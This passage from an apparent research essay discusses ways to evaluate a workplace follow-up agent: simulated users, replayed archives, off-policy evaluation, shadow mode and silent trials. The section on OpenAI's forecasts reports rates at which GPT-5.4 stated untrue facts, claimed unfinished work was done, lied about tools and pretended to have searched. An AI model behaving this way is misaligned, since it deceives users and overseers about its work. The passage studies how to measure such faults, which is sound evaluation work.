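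Simulation may be unreliable even when a company uses it only to compare two designs of an agent, because any bias may not affect both equally. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think so, based on 2,000 simulated conversations and a parallel study with 290 people. In some conversations, a job candidate negotiated salary and a start date with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had an incentive to hide something, such as a product's unsuitability.

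The researchers varied the AI's behavior, including its warmth and whether it revealed some of its reasoning. They also varied how outgoing and agreeable the simulated people were. In the simulated negotiations, personality influenced the results much more than the AI's design did. With real people, the design mattered more, especially whether the AI showed its reasoning. In the conversation about the unsuitable product, showing the reasoning lowered an automatic rating of the AI's truthfulness in simulation but raised it with real people, though those people found the AI less truthful when they could see its reasoning.

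The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers could choose the personalities of the simulated people but not those of the real participants. Of the 290 participants, 265 counted as highly agreeable, which left too little variation to measure an effect well. The causal analysis also had no conventional tests of statistical significance. The reversed effect of showing the reasoning is harder to explain by a lack of disagreeable people. If the made-up company were deciding whether its agent should explain why it had sent each reminder, a simulation could plausibly lead it to choose the wrong design.

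### How a simulated experiment changes its own population

Comparisons between designs face another problem, even when a simulator imitates individuals well. Suppose the company wants to know whether people answer a blunt reminder more often than a friendly one. It asks a language model to play a 40-year-old project manager and shows it one of the reminders. The model fills in the rest of the person from everything it has read, including the reminder. A blunt reminder suggests that the recipient has already ignored polite ones, so the model may play a different kind of person for each reminder.

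Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this user drift. Let *a* be the reminder, *x* everything about the recipient that the description leaves open, and R(*a*, *x*) the chance that such a person answers. In a real trial, the company assigns the reminders at random, so both reach the same mixture of people on average:

Response to *a* in a real trial = Σ R(*a*, *x*) × P(*x*)

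In a simulation, the mixture can depend on the reminder:

Response to *a* in a simulation = Σ R(*a*, *x*) × P(*x* | *a*)

Suppose that overloaded people answer 20% of reminders and others answer 60%, regardless of the wording. If the model treats 75% of the people who get the blunt reminder as overloaded, 30% of them will answer. If it treats 25% of the people who get the friendly reminder as overloaded, 50% of them will answer. The friendly wording appears to raise the response rate by 20 percentage points, although it has no effect on anybody.

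To detect drift, the tester can ask the simulated people about something the message could not have changed, such as how many projects they had before it arrived. In a real randomized trial, both groups should give roughly the same answers. To measure the difference, Lin and colleagues compare the share of each group that gave each answer, add up the gaps, and halve the total. The result ranges from 0, meaning no difference, to 1, meaning no overlap. In the example, asking people whether they were already overloaded would give 0.5. With few conversations, the measure will rise above zero by chance, so a small value does not prove drift.

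Lin and colleagues looked for drift in an opinion survey that began with a leading statement, and in conversations where an agent praised or criticised a book or film. They found it in most of the models tested. Two of the smallest and oldest models showed very little drift in the film conversations, possibly because they were worse at guessing a person's background from the context. If so, a company can't count on newer models to remove the problem.

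A partial remedy is to fix more of the person's characteristics in advance and keep them the same in both groups. Lin and colleagues had the model supply missing details and then wrote the same details into both versions of the person. In the survey, adding general facts such as income and education at first increased drift for several models, but adding details closely related to the question reduced it. The method also worked for many models in the book and film conversations, though it made little difference for GPT-OSS-20B. For the reminder, the company should specify the recipient's workload and how many reminders they have already had, since these details are more relevant than job title and age.

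### Attempts to make simulated people more realistic

Other researchers have tried to learn realistic behaviour from records of real conversations. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), which compares simulators with real chatbot users in a collection called WildChat, shows why advice from one setting may not carry over to another. Simulated customers wrote too much in τ-bench, but the simulators in this comparison wrote too little in each message. Real users averaged 113 words per message over 4.3 turns. Simulators prompted with a description of a person or situation wrote 68 to 88 words per message and mostly continued for six to nine turns. Adding a limit on length reduced the number of turns to 4.5, but the messages were still too short. A simulator trained on real conversations without further guidance stopped too early, after 3.6 turns.

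*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses an automated search to find better personas. For each task, a program writes ten personas that set how the simulator communicates without changing its goal. One might make it answer only one question at a time, or leave the order number out of its opening message. A language model repeatedly rewrites the program, and the search favours versions whose conversations look human to a classifier and cover the range of behaviour in real ones. The classifier uses 19 measures, such as message length and how often the user pushes back.

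Sixteen people then read 87 retail conversations without being told whether each customer was real. They took the customers with these personas for human 80.4% of the time, the real people 80.0% of the time, and the ordinary simulator 46.5% of the time.

The search produced personas that satisfied the classifier without reproducing much of how real users behaved. In a further test on RealUserSim, a dataset of 600 WildChat conversations with 460 users, the classifier gave the simulated users a 0.99 probability of being human, the same as for real users. But the simulated users averaged 49.7 on the four behavioural scores from the User-Sim Index, against 81.4 for people, and their clarification score was no better than that of the ordinary simulator.

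The same researchers also tested whether training with the personas helped an agent work with real people. They trained one agent on conversations with the ordinary simulator and another on a mixture that included the new personas. In a double-blind study, 36 people held 239 conversations with the agents. The agent trained with the personas succeeded in 36.4% of its conversations, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. Participants reported unwanted actions in 10.2% of conversations with the persona-trained agent and 18.6% with the other.

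The abstract reports a relative improvement in success of 23%. The absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points, and if each agent had half the conversations, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A comparison within tasks was more favourable, and the odds of success roughly doubled. The drop in unwanted actions is encouraging for agents that write to colleagues, but the conversations were again about shopping and flights, and participants saw on-screen suggestions for what to say.

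This experiment suggests that better personas make better training material, but it doesn't establish that they predict how well an agent will do with people. To test that, the researchers would have had to forecast both success rates from the simulations and compare the forecasts with the observed 36.4% and 29.5%. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also found that training with a more realistic simulator improved how an assistant engaged with users but had little effect on how well it solved problems. A company might therefore improve its agent's manner with a simulator but still need another way to decide whether the agent is ready.

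A simulator also has to predict how people will react to agents that were not in the data used to fit it. A tester can check this with a form of counterfactual validation: fit the simulator to conversations with one agent, then compare how simulated and real users react to a noticeably worse one. If the real users become angry or give up while the simulated ones carry on politely, the simulator only reproduces how people behave when things go well. This check is particularly relevant to the made-up company, which wants to know what happens when its follow-up agent starts making mistakes.

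### People who know each other

Most of these comparisons used paid participants who played customers and dealt with an unfamiliar agent. Cohen et al. specified that everyone in their conversations was a stranger. The WildChat users had needs of their own, but they were talking to a chatbot they could close at any time. None of the studies compared simulated colleagues with real colleagues who had worked together before.

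A customer who contacts a shop wants something from it, and the conversation usually ends when the problem is solved. Someone who gets a reminder from the follow-up agent may not have wanted to hear from it. They also have to work with the person whose task prompted the reminder, and may remember that the same agent embarrassed them last week. The customer studies can't show whether a simulator gets a colleague's reactions right, though they do show that it can get much simpler reactions wrong.

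Giving each simulated colleague a long biography would only partly help. In the earlier example, the manager had told her team in person that she was waiting for a figure from the finance department. A simulated manager won't know this unless the tester writes it into her description, but a tester who knows it can already see that the reminder is pointless. The same goes for the poster at Google that its owner didn't want to share yet. Testers can use a simulation to try many versions of a secret that somebody has thought of, but not to find out which secrets a team actually has.

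The direct comparisons between simulated and real people also leave out group behaviour. They all involved one person talking to one agent, whereas the follow-up agent writes in channels with ten or more members. Some people at Google stopped helping each other after an agent replied, and a tester could put ten language models in a channel to see whether they do the same. Even if they did, that would be weak evidence about real teams until someone had compared simulated groups with real ones.

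The company could make such a comparison on a small scale. It could use the method in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), which is to summarise what the user wanted in each real conversation, have the simulator pursue the same goal, and compare the two sets of conversations on eight dimensions, including length, emotion, knowledge and errors. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a subset of the simulated tasks, with easy and hard ones from every domain. For the follow-up agent, the subset should cover all four action classes, and the people should be volunteers who already work together. The company could then see whether a simulator that predicts their answers to questions in a channel also predicts how they react to private reminders.

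## Replaying past messages

A company can test an agent by replaying real messages from its chat archive instead of inventing colleagues. The projects, deadlines and half-finished sentences are real, but the recorded replies only fit until the agent does something that isn't in the record.

### From recorded threads to a failure rate

In a basic replay, the tester draws a random sample of recorded threads, cuts each one, and keeps only the part before the cut, called the prefix. The agent reads the prefix and either writes the next message or decides to stay silent. The test software blocks any message from being sent, and a person or a language model grades it against fixed criteria. To estimate how often a certain fault occurs, the tester divides the number of prefixes that led to it by the total number of prefixes. If 12 of 4,000 prefixes led to a message that would have given information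 to the wrong people, the estimated rate is 0.3%.

A tester who always cuts the history just before a recorded message tests only moments when somebody had a reason to write. The follow-up agent also has to decide whether to write during quiet periods, so the tester should choose some cuts by time instead of by message.

The prefix also has to keep early messages in their original places. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) gave six models the same signs of a user's distress, either together in one message or spread over 21 turns of everyday requests. Four models met the standards of experienced mental health support workers in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Workplace disclosures can also depend on scattered facts. For example, an outsider may have joined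 the channel three days before somebody asked about a confidential figure. Giving the agent a summary of the thread would make the danger easier to notice than it is in practice.

If the prefixes are good, a replay provides solid evidence about the agent's first new message, because the history *h* really occurred. It provides no evidence about the reaction *r* to that message.

### How soon the recorded replies stop fitting

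To test more than one message, the tester can let the agent write its own turns and copy everyone else's from the record. This works until the divergence point, where the agent's message first differs in meaning from the recorded one. If the agent matches the record on 80% of turns, independently each time, the chance that a thread is still on the recorded path after *n* turns is 0.8 to the power *n*, or 33% after five turns and 11% after ten. To keep half the threads on the path for ten turns, the agent would have to match the record on 93% of turns.

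Turns in the same thread are probably not independent. Suppose instead that half the threads are routine and the agent matches every turn in them, while it matches 60% of turns in the other half. It still matches 80% of first turns, but about half the threads remain on the original path after ten turns. Nearly all of those are routine, so the longest replays show how the agent behaves when there is little to get wrong.

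Researchers can force a replay to follow the recorded conversation. *Tokengeist* (2026) uses replay to trace which earlier turns an agent's output came from. The method copies the user's turns and has a model rewrite the assistant's, but fixes in advance whether each turn is a reply or a tool call. In 16.4–20.2% of assistant turns, the model needed an extra instruction to produce the recorded kind of turn, typically because it called a tool where the original assistant had asked the user a question. Forcing the kind of turn is reasonable for tracing, but in a test of the follow-up agent it would remove the choices that the tester wanted to observe.

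Ignoring the divergence can change whether an agent passes. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for scenarios where one model passed and another failed when each talked to a simulated user who reacted to it. They then gave the failing model the user messages from the passing model's conversation, and 45.8% of the failures became passes. When they gave the passing model the user messages from the failing model's conversation, 54.2% of the passes became failures. When a model got the user messages from its own earlier conversation, only 3.6% of verdicts changed.

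The overall pass rates were similar, at 35.0% with replayed users and 36.5% with reacting ones. A company that looked only at the average could conclude that replay was accurate, even if it was wrong about many individual cases. The users were simulated, and the 3.6% comparison reused old messages instead of starting a fresh conversation, so ordinary variation between conversations may explain some of the changed verdicts.

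Fixed messages can work if the tester writes them to make sense after almost any reply. Peart and colleagues sent every model the same 25 messages, regardless of its replies. For example, the user asks for a photo caption and then for a less cheesy one. In a check of 750 turns from 30 conversations, a language model flagged 55 as following oddly from the previous reply, but the researcher who reviewed them found none serious enough to affect the conversation. The company could write similar scripts for routine requests to its agent, such as asking for a summary and then a shorter one. Few conversations in its archive will still make sense if the agent's replies change.

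### Estimating one agent's results from another's log

*Off-policy evaluation* is a mathematical way to use old records without assuming that the recorded replies still fit. It uses the logs of one policy to estimate how well another would do, where a *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain the standard method in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. It gives more weight to the logged cases that the new policy would produce more often than the old one did.

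Let π_old(*m* | *h*) be the probability that whoever wrote the logged messages would write *m* after the history *h*, and let π_new(*m* | *h*) be the same probability for the agent under test. A thread with *T* such messages gets the weight

W = [π_new(*m*₁ | *h*₁) / π_old(*m*₁ | *h*₁)] × … × [π_new(*m*_T | *h*_T) / π_old(*m*_T | *h*_T)]

The estimate is the average, over all logged threads, of W times the thread's value. The probability of people's reactions, P, cancels out because it's the same for a given message and history whichever policy is in use. This makes the method very attractive for agents that write to people, since nobody can specify P.

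Suppose an earlier version of the follow-up agent chose reminders at random, sending a short one 80% of the time and a detailed one 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 reminders, people answered 240 of the 800 short ones and 100 of the 200 detailed ones, or 34% overall. A new version would send the detailed reminder 60% of the time. Each detailed reminder in the log gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and each short one gets 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The estimated response rate for the new version is (100 × 3 + 240 × 0.5) / 1,000, or 42%.

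The calculation requires *coverage*, which means that the old policy must sometimes have taken each action the new one might take. If the old policy had never sent a detailed reminder, no weighting could show how people respond to one.

Even with coverage, the method breaks down in longer exchanges because the weights multiply. If a thread contained ten such reminders, all of them detailed, its weight would be 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. The old version would produce such a thread about once in ten million threads, and the new version about once in 165. The log will almost certainly contain none, and if it did contain one, that thread would far outweigh the rest. Jiang and Xie call this the "curse of horizon". In their guarantee, the possible error grows with the square root of C^T / *n*, where C is the largest ratio for a single message, T is the number of messages in a thread, and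 *n* is the number of threads. With a ratio of 3, every additional message triples the number of threads needed for the same accuracy.

Weighting each message separately avoids the multiplication. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains, in the context of training agents, that this corrects for what the new policy would do after each stored history, but the histories still come from the old policy. A replay that stops after one message has the same limitation.

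A well-known success of off-policy evaluation relied on random choices and a large log. In 2009, Yahoo's front page showed some visitors a news article chosen at random from a pool of about 20. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used the log to test new rules for choosing articles. Its replay method keeps only the visits where the new rule would have picked the article that the visitor actually saw. With K articles shown at random, it keeps about one visit in K, and those visits are a fair sample. The log had about 40 million events, so roughly 2 million would remain. The click rates calculated this way closely matched those from live visitors.

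Each message in a conversation affects the next, whereas one visitor's click on a news page has little effect on what the next visitor does. The method would therefore have to match whole sequences of messages. If the message at each of ten turns was picked at random from 20 options, about one thread in ten trillion would match. Discarding most of the log also distorts the results for a system that learns as it goes. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this "time acceleration", because the system gets only a fraction of the events it would have had while the world changes by the same amount. An agent that learned from colleagues' reactions would look slower to adapt than it was.

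Free text makes all of this harder because there is no list of 20 options. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* that logged messages come from people or complicated systems, so their probabilities are very hard to estimate, and that no log comes close to covering everything an agent might say. For the follow-up agent, π_old would be the probability that a project lead wrote one exact sentence on a particular day. Before launch, coverage fails completely because nobody at the company has ever received a reminder from a program, so the log contains no reactions to one.

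Jiang and colleagues estimate the overall ratio between the logged and new conversations directly, without modelling whoever wrote the log. They start from a pretrained language model, which already captures similarities between sentences. On flight booking and small talk, their estimates agreed with human ratings better than earlier automatic methods did. But the logged speakers were dialogue systems, and the estimates are still only accurate when the new system isn't too different from the old ones. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) instead train a model on the log to predict how the environment responds, then let the new agent act in that simulated environment. This method ranked agents well on several benchmarks. But when an agent works with a team, its environment is the colleagues, so the method is another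 way of simulating them.

The company could still use off-policy evaluation for decisions with few options. Once the agent is running, it could choose at random between reminding someone today, reminding them tomorrow and not reminding them at all. About a third of the logged choices would then match any new timing rule and could be used to test it. Recommendation systems often include a little randomness for this purpose. This method can't help the company decide whether to let the agent write to anyone in the first place, because there is no log until the agent starts writing.

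### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI has used replay to forecast how often new ChatGPT models will misbehave, then checked the forecasts after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method, which they call deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method avoids most of the divergence problem by stopping after one response.

The researchers took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply. Because the conversations were real, the model had few clues that it was being tested. An automated audit searched the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a language model counted the known kinds. After the new model's release, the researchers graded its real conversations in the same way. They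 analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of behaviour.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they had found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. The simulation did better there because its sample was larger and more natural, which allowed it to detect a rare behaviour.

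It also predicted the rates themselves fairly well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour really occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

But the simulation did not beat the simplest forecast overall, which was that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it was better on 11 of 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was better on 8 of 11 behaviours. Where the rate had changed less, it was better on only 3 of 9. Unfortunately, nobody knows before release which behaviours will change. The following behaviours would all matter in an agent that works with colleagues:

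| Incidents per 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Simulation's forecast | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it had reason to think untrue | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
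| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 12.1 | 16.0 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Its largest error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, whereas simply assuming the previous model's rate would have been too low by a factor of about 3. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found it when they later audited a simulation of that release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour that they knew of in these releases, so finding it is weak evidence of how many new kinds the audit would miss.

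To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. The model and the type of conversation were the same, so any difference from its actual rates had to come from the test environment. To isolate the effect of using old conversations, they then compared its behaviour on those prefixes with its behaviour on prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect their software for generating replies, which differed from the software real users had, and say they have since fixed this.

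The team registered an initial set of forecasts before GPT-5.4 was released. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. The team later corrected a copying error in the previous model's rate for fabricated facts. The error had made the simulation look better by comparison.

Replaying a sample of messages can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect these experiments to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

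### Other people's conversations as a substitute

An organisation without a suitable archive might be able to use a public one. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The conversations dated from 2023 and 2024, but the resulting misalignment rates resembled those of recent models in real use. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent conversations.

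The public data did much worse on six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll associated with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. About two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations had only one or two user messages, and the sample contained little of the long, tool-based work that agents do. The made-up company would have the same problem if it tested its follow-up agent on another company's chats or a public collection of emails. It might learn whether the agent makes things up, but not whether it understands how the company's own teams use shared documents.

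### Replaying the tools as well

The follow-up agent reads calendars and documents before it writes, so a replay has to supply them as they were at the time of the conversation. If the agent searches today's calendar while replaying a conversation from March, it may find the meeting that eventually settled the matter. Its judgement would then seem better than it is, because it used information that wasn't available in March. If the agent can also change a live calendar, the test could disrupt colleagues' real meetings.

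Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose giving a new model the tool results that an earlier agent got. Their example is an agent that investigates database failures at a cloud computing company. A tester could change the model, rerun an old investigation with the same evidence and see whether the new model reaches the same diagnosis. They present this as a design and have yet to run the full trials. The replay diverges if the new agent asks for something the earlier one never looked up, because there is no recorded answer to give it.

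OpenAI fills such gaps with a language model that imitates the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions in which its employees had used an agent based on GPT-5.4. To make the imitation accurate, OpenAI gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool requests and results, and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. The simulated version passed as the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

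The judge was also based on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had repeatedly adjusted the imitation to fool it, so an experienced engineer might still notice differences. A more useful check compared how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in simulation and in real sessions, and found similar rates. These sessions also came from the part of the traffic for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code. For the follow-up agent, the company would need to reconstruct each channel's members, each document's contents and everyone's permissions as they stood at the cut. Without the old member list, a grader couldn't tell whether a message was a disclosure.

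### What a team's archive leaves out

OpenAI's forecasts are encouraging for faults that a grader can see in the agent's own message, such as an invented fact, but they are much weaker evidence about messages to colleagues. The chat study excluded conversations from employees and ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and any with attached files. The coding study used sessions in which employees worked with the agent, but nobody measured how the agent's messages affected the rest of their team. Almost every prefix also ended with a person who wanted an answer, whereas the follow-up agent often has to decide whether anyone wants to hear from it.

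Generating only a single response can also miss failures that develop over several turns. Shapira and colleagues saw an agent give in to a persistent complaint after starting with a reasonable reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts, but this may hold for invented facts and forbidden content because a model can produce them in any reply.

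The company's archive also comes from teams that had no agent. Even though OpenAI was replacing one chatbot with a similar one, old prefixes still caused some error. Adding an agent to a team for the first time is a bigger change. People may start asking it questions they used to ask each other, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, as some did at Google. The company would be closer to OpenAI's position when testing an update to an agent that had been in its channels for months.

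Even where staff have agreed to its use, the archive is a selective record of their work. It leaves out hallway conversations, phone calls and deleted messages. It will also lack some private channels, which probably contain the kind of information most needed to test for disclosures.

Silence is particularly hard to interpret. When a question has no written reply, a colleague may have missed it, decided it wasn't worth answering, or walked over to the other person's desk. Suppose a replay finds 100 questions with no written answer after a day, and the agent would have sent a reminder about each. If people had answered 60 of them in person, at most 40 of the reminders could have been useful. A grader with only the archive would see 100 sensible reminders. The company could better estimate how many would have been useful by choosing a random sample of last week's unanswered questions and asking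 the people involved what happened, while they still remember.

Grading also takes a long time if it requires someone who knows the team. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a replay of 20,000 messages should contain about 20 harmful ones, and grading all 20,000 at two minutes each would take almost 670 hours. A language model could do the first pass, but it would have the same trouble as the agent recognising that a poster isn't ready for others to see.

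### A replayed thread, continued

Suppose Maya asks in the team channel on Monday at ten whether a supplier has signed its contract, and she names Tom. The next message in the record is from Tuesday at nine, when Tom writes that the supplier wants to change a clause. On Wednesday, Maya writes that she will delay the order. On Thursday, Tom posts the signed contract.

The tester cuts off the thread at 3 p.m. on Monday. The follow-up agent finds an unanswered question and sends Tom a private reminder with a link to it. A grader can judge this message well. It goes to the right person and reveals nothing confidential, although five hours may be a little soon for a reminder.

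This is the divergence point, because nobody in the record reminded Tom. If the tester lets the recorded messages continue, Tom's answer arrives the next morning and the reminder seems to have worked. But Tom wrote that answer without a reminder. The agent can't change what anyone does in this kind of replay, so none of its reminders can have any effect. The real Tom might have replied to the agent privately and left Maya without an answer, promised a date he couldn't meet because he felt under pressure, or already told Maya over lunch.

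Now suppose the agent reacts to Tom's answer by searching for the disputed clause. It finds in a legal document that the supplier is short of money, and it posts this in the channel, where one of the supplier's managers is a guest. The message is harmful, but the tester shouldn't count it toward the failure rate yet, because the agent wrote it after a history that never happened, in which Tom received a reminder and answered in public.

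The tester can make a new cut in the original thread just after Tom's answer on Tuesday, where the history is real and contains no reminder. If the agent discloses the supplier's problems again, the failure belongs in the results for Tuesday's cut. If it doesn't, the developers should still fix the fault, because the agent could easily encounter both a reminder and a public answer once it is in use. By cutting the same thread in several places, the tester can examine many messages without relying on replies that no longer fit. However, the cuts are correlated, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of cuts.

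The tester needs a simulated Tom to find out what the agent does after its reminder. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a method that reuses a shared opening instead of regenerating it, and branches at the points where an agent's choices start to matter. Here the tester could keep the real thread up to Monday afternoon and continue it with three versions of Tom. The first answers privately, so the agent should make sure that Maya hears. The second promises the contract by Wednesday, which the agent shouldn't announce as certain. The third says he has already told Maya, so the agent should leave him alone. A failure in any branch is worth fixing, but the branches don't show how often the real Tom would respond in each way.

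## Shadow mode and dry-run logs

A replay depends on how well the tester reconstructs the past. Shadow mode avoids the reconstruction by giving the agent a copy of each message as colleagues send it. The agent reads the current calendars, documents and member lists, then decides whether to write. If it writes a message, the software stores it where only the testers can see it. The testers later compare the agent's choices with what people did.

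In shadow mode, the agent can't look up how a discussion ended, because the discussion is still going on. It also has to keep up with the messages on a busy Monday morning and handle whatever the chat service delivers, including messages that people edit a minute later. The test still diverges from real use each time a message is withheld, because colleagues carry on without having read it.

The Amazon Web Services guide *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends running a new version of an agent alongside the current one on copied traffic and comparing their outputs. The made-up company has no current version, so it has to compare its follow-up agent's output with its staff's.

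### Silent trials in medicine

Medical researchers usually call shadow mode a *silent trial*, although McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) note that some prefer "shadow trial" or "silent evaluation". In these trials, an AI model makes predictions about current patients, but their clinicians don't see the predictions.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which a model did no better than guessing. The model used ultrasound images to predict which children with a swollen kidney had an obstruction that would need surgery. In earlier testing, its AUROC was 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher risk than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new images and hid its predictions from the clinical team. Its AUROC fell to 0.50,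 the score expected from guessing. At the chosen cutoff, the model classed all 523 observations as obstructed, although only 136 were.

The new patients were younger, and the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, but adjusting for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.84. They had used the same data to find the fault, so they retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, where it scored 0.92. It caught 99% of the obstructed kidneys but also flagged 48% of the others.

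The follow-up agent could also do well in a replay but fail in live use because of a simple difference in the data. For example, if the archive contains people's names where the live chat service supplies account numbers, the agent might be unable to identify the person it should remind.

Silent trials vary widely in what they measure. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) announces a worldwide review of them, which found no formal guidelines for running one. Some trials focused on measures that weren't clinically useful, and others reported the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in the clinic. The announcement doesn't report how often tools that passed a silent trial went on to help patients, which a company borrowing the method would most like to know. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review and worked on the kidney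 trial, would like silent trials to become mandatory.

El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, looked more broadly at how hospitals evaluate AI after developing it. They found only 18 studies and reports that met their criteria, some of them silent trials. Evidence from live use was scarce and came mainly from high-income countries, much of it from radiology. Because they included only peer-reviewed work in English, they would have missed trials that hospitals and vendors did not publish, and failed trials may be the least likely to reach a journal.

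The problems that El Arab and colleagues report include extra work for staff and signs that clinicians trusted AI too readily. A silent trial can't expose either, because clinicians never see the output. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends using the silent phase to look for missing data, delays and patients the model can't handle, and leaving overreliance and disruption to later studies with clinicians. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), by contrast, lists the effect on workflow among the things a shadow deployment can assess. A shadow deployment can measure how long the software takes, but not how often it interrupts people.

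### What to count as correct

The kidney researchers could check each prediction against whether the patient eventually had surgery, but a message to a colleague has no single right answer. If someone asks when the office reopens, "Monday" and "Monday at eight, but the lift is broken" may both be good replies, and a program that measured overlap with the human's wording would score one of them lower.

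*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that graders often rated AI-drafted replies to patients as highly as clinicians' own replies, or higher. But in live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always edited them before sending. High ratings therefore don't show that anyone would send a draft, and a draft can differ from the human's text without being wrong. When reviewers check the follow-up agent's answers to questions, they should compare the facts with those in the colleague's reply, keeping in mind that the colleague may be wrong.

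Agreement with what people did is an even worse standard for proactive messages. The company wants the follow-up agent because people leave questions unanswered. If nobody reminded Tom about Maya's question but the agent would have, counting the difference as an error would penalise the agent for doing its job.

People also disagree about timing. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, 89 participants in 35 group chats wrote 384 messages that might have helped their own discussions. They then marked the best moment for each message and the range of moments they would have accepted. They all chose the same best moment for only 30% of the messages, but 77% had at least one moment that everyone accepted. One participant's choice fell within another's acceptable range 76.1% of the time but matched the other's best moment only 40.6% of the time, so a test that allowed only one correct moment would fail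 most human choices.

Choosing the right moment is easier with hindsight. When the 15 models tested could read the whole conversation before choosing, 92.7% of their choices were acceptable to at least one participant. When they had to decide turn by turn, as an agent does in shadow mode, only 50.5% were. People from outside the group managed 53.7% under the same turn-by-turn conditions. A reviewer who reads a log days later might likewise fault a reminder because a colleague answered ten minutes afterwards, which the agent could not have known.

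The participants wrote each of these messages because they thought it would help, and they judged only 4% of the time that a message should never appear. The results are therefore about when to send a useful message, whereas an agent in a team channel more often has to decide whether to send anything.

### Silence and the base rate

Suppose a shadow run covers 10,000 moments, of which 300 call for a message. The agent writes in 90% of those 300 and wrongly writes in 3% of the other 9,700.

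| | Moments that call for a message | Moments that call for silence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent writes | 270 | 291 |
| Agent stays silent | 30 | 9,409 |

The agent makes the right choice 9,679 times, so it is about 97% accurate, but more than half of the 561 messages it would send are unwanted. A program that never sent a message would be right 9,700 times.

The problem shows up in an agent's *precision*, the share of its messages that are wanted. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of moments that call for a message. Let *s* be the share of those moments in which the agent writes, and *f* the share of the remaining moments in which it writes.

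Precision = *b* × *s* / (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

With a base rate of 3%, precision is 48%, so about 104 of the 200 messages that the follow-up agent sends each day would be unwanted. To reach 90% precision while still sending the 270 useful messages, the agent could make only 30 mistakes in the 9,700 quiet moments. That means *f* would have to fall from 3% to about 0.3%.

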